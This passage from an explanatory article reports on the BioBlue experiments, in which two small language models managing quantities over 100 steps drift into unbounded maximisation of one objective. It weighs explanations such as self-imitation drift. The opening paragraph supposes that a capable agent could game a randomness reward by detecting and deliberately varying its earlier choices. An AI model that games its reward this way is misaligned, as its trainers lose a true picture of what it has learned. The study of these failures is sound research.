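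More capable agents may also be harder to train this way. The reward trains an agent to choose randomly only if the agent can't tell which lengths it chose before. An agent that found a clue to its earlier choices could get more reward by deliberately switching, as in the two-round example, and would then learn a rule for varying its choices instead of a gap.

### Balancing two objectives for a hundred steps

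Nearly all these experiments test single choices or short runs. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) had two small 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, manage simple quantities in runs of 100 steps. They ran each model ten times on each of four tasks. After every step, the model saw the new state and its rewards in text.

Both models could usually keep one quantity near a target. They were less successful at harvesting a renewable resource, where one took too little and the other too much. The worst failures came when they had two objectives. In one task, they had to keep two independent quantities near their targets. In the other, they divided a limited harvest between two goals, each with diminishing returns. Three runs show how this went wrong:

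| Run | What the model did | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, two targets | from step 31, kept raising its intake of B, with brief interruptions | A 3 above target, B 10,978 above |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, two goals | evened the totals at 149 and 151 by step 7, then gave everything to A from step 11 | A 1,076, B 154 |
| GPT-4o mini, two goals, with a hint to balance them | began with an even split, then gave everything to B from step 6 | A 125, B 1,105 |

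The hint generally improved performance considerably, though not in the last of these runs. Some runs stayed balanced to the end. Pihlakas and Kuriakose show that the drift happens, but they chose their examples to illustrate the failures and don't report how often each kind occurred.

They conclude that the models still seem biased toward maximizing a single objective without limit. Fixed weights might explain the behavior in the two-goal task. If a model weighted the raw totals equally and ignored the diminishing returns, every way of dividing ten units would score the same, including giving all ten to A.

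Fixed weights can't explain the run with two targets. Once B is above its target, taking more B lowers its reward without raising the other, because the two quantities are independent. The result is Pareto-dominated, so no positive weights on the two rewards would favor it. GPT-4o mini also didn't act as if it simply wanted as much B as possible. It could have taken a huge amount at once, but it took 15, then 20, then 25, and was taking 325 by step 99.

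That sequence looks more like a model continuing a pattern of numbers. Pihlakas and Kuriakose include this among their hypotheses as "self-imitation drift", in which a model increasingly copies its own recent actions. They also suggest that training may combine objectives linearly, that models may fall back on maximization when confused, or that long repetition may shift their internal state. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations or show whether larger or newer models would drift, although the failures appeared well before the run's history filled the models' context windows.

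One test for self-imitation would be to show the model the current quantities and rewards at each step but hide its earlier actions. If the model were copying itself, the runaway sequences should mostly disappear, but if it had settled on maximizing B, it would keep taking more.
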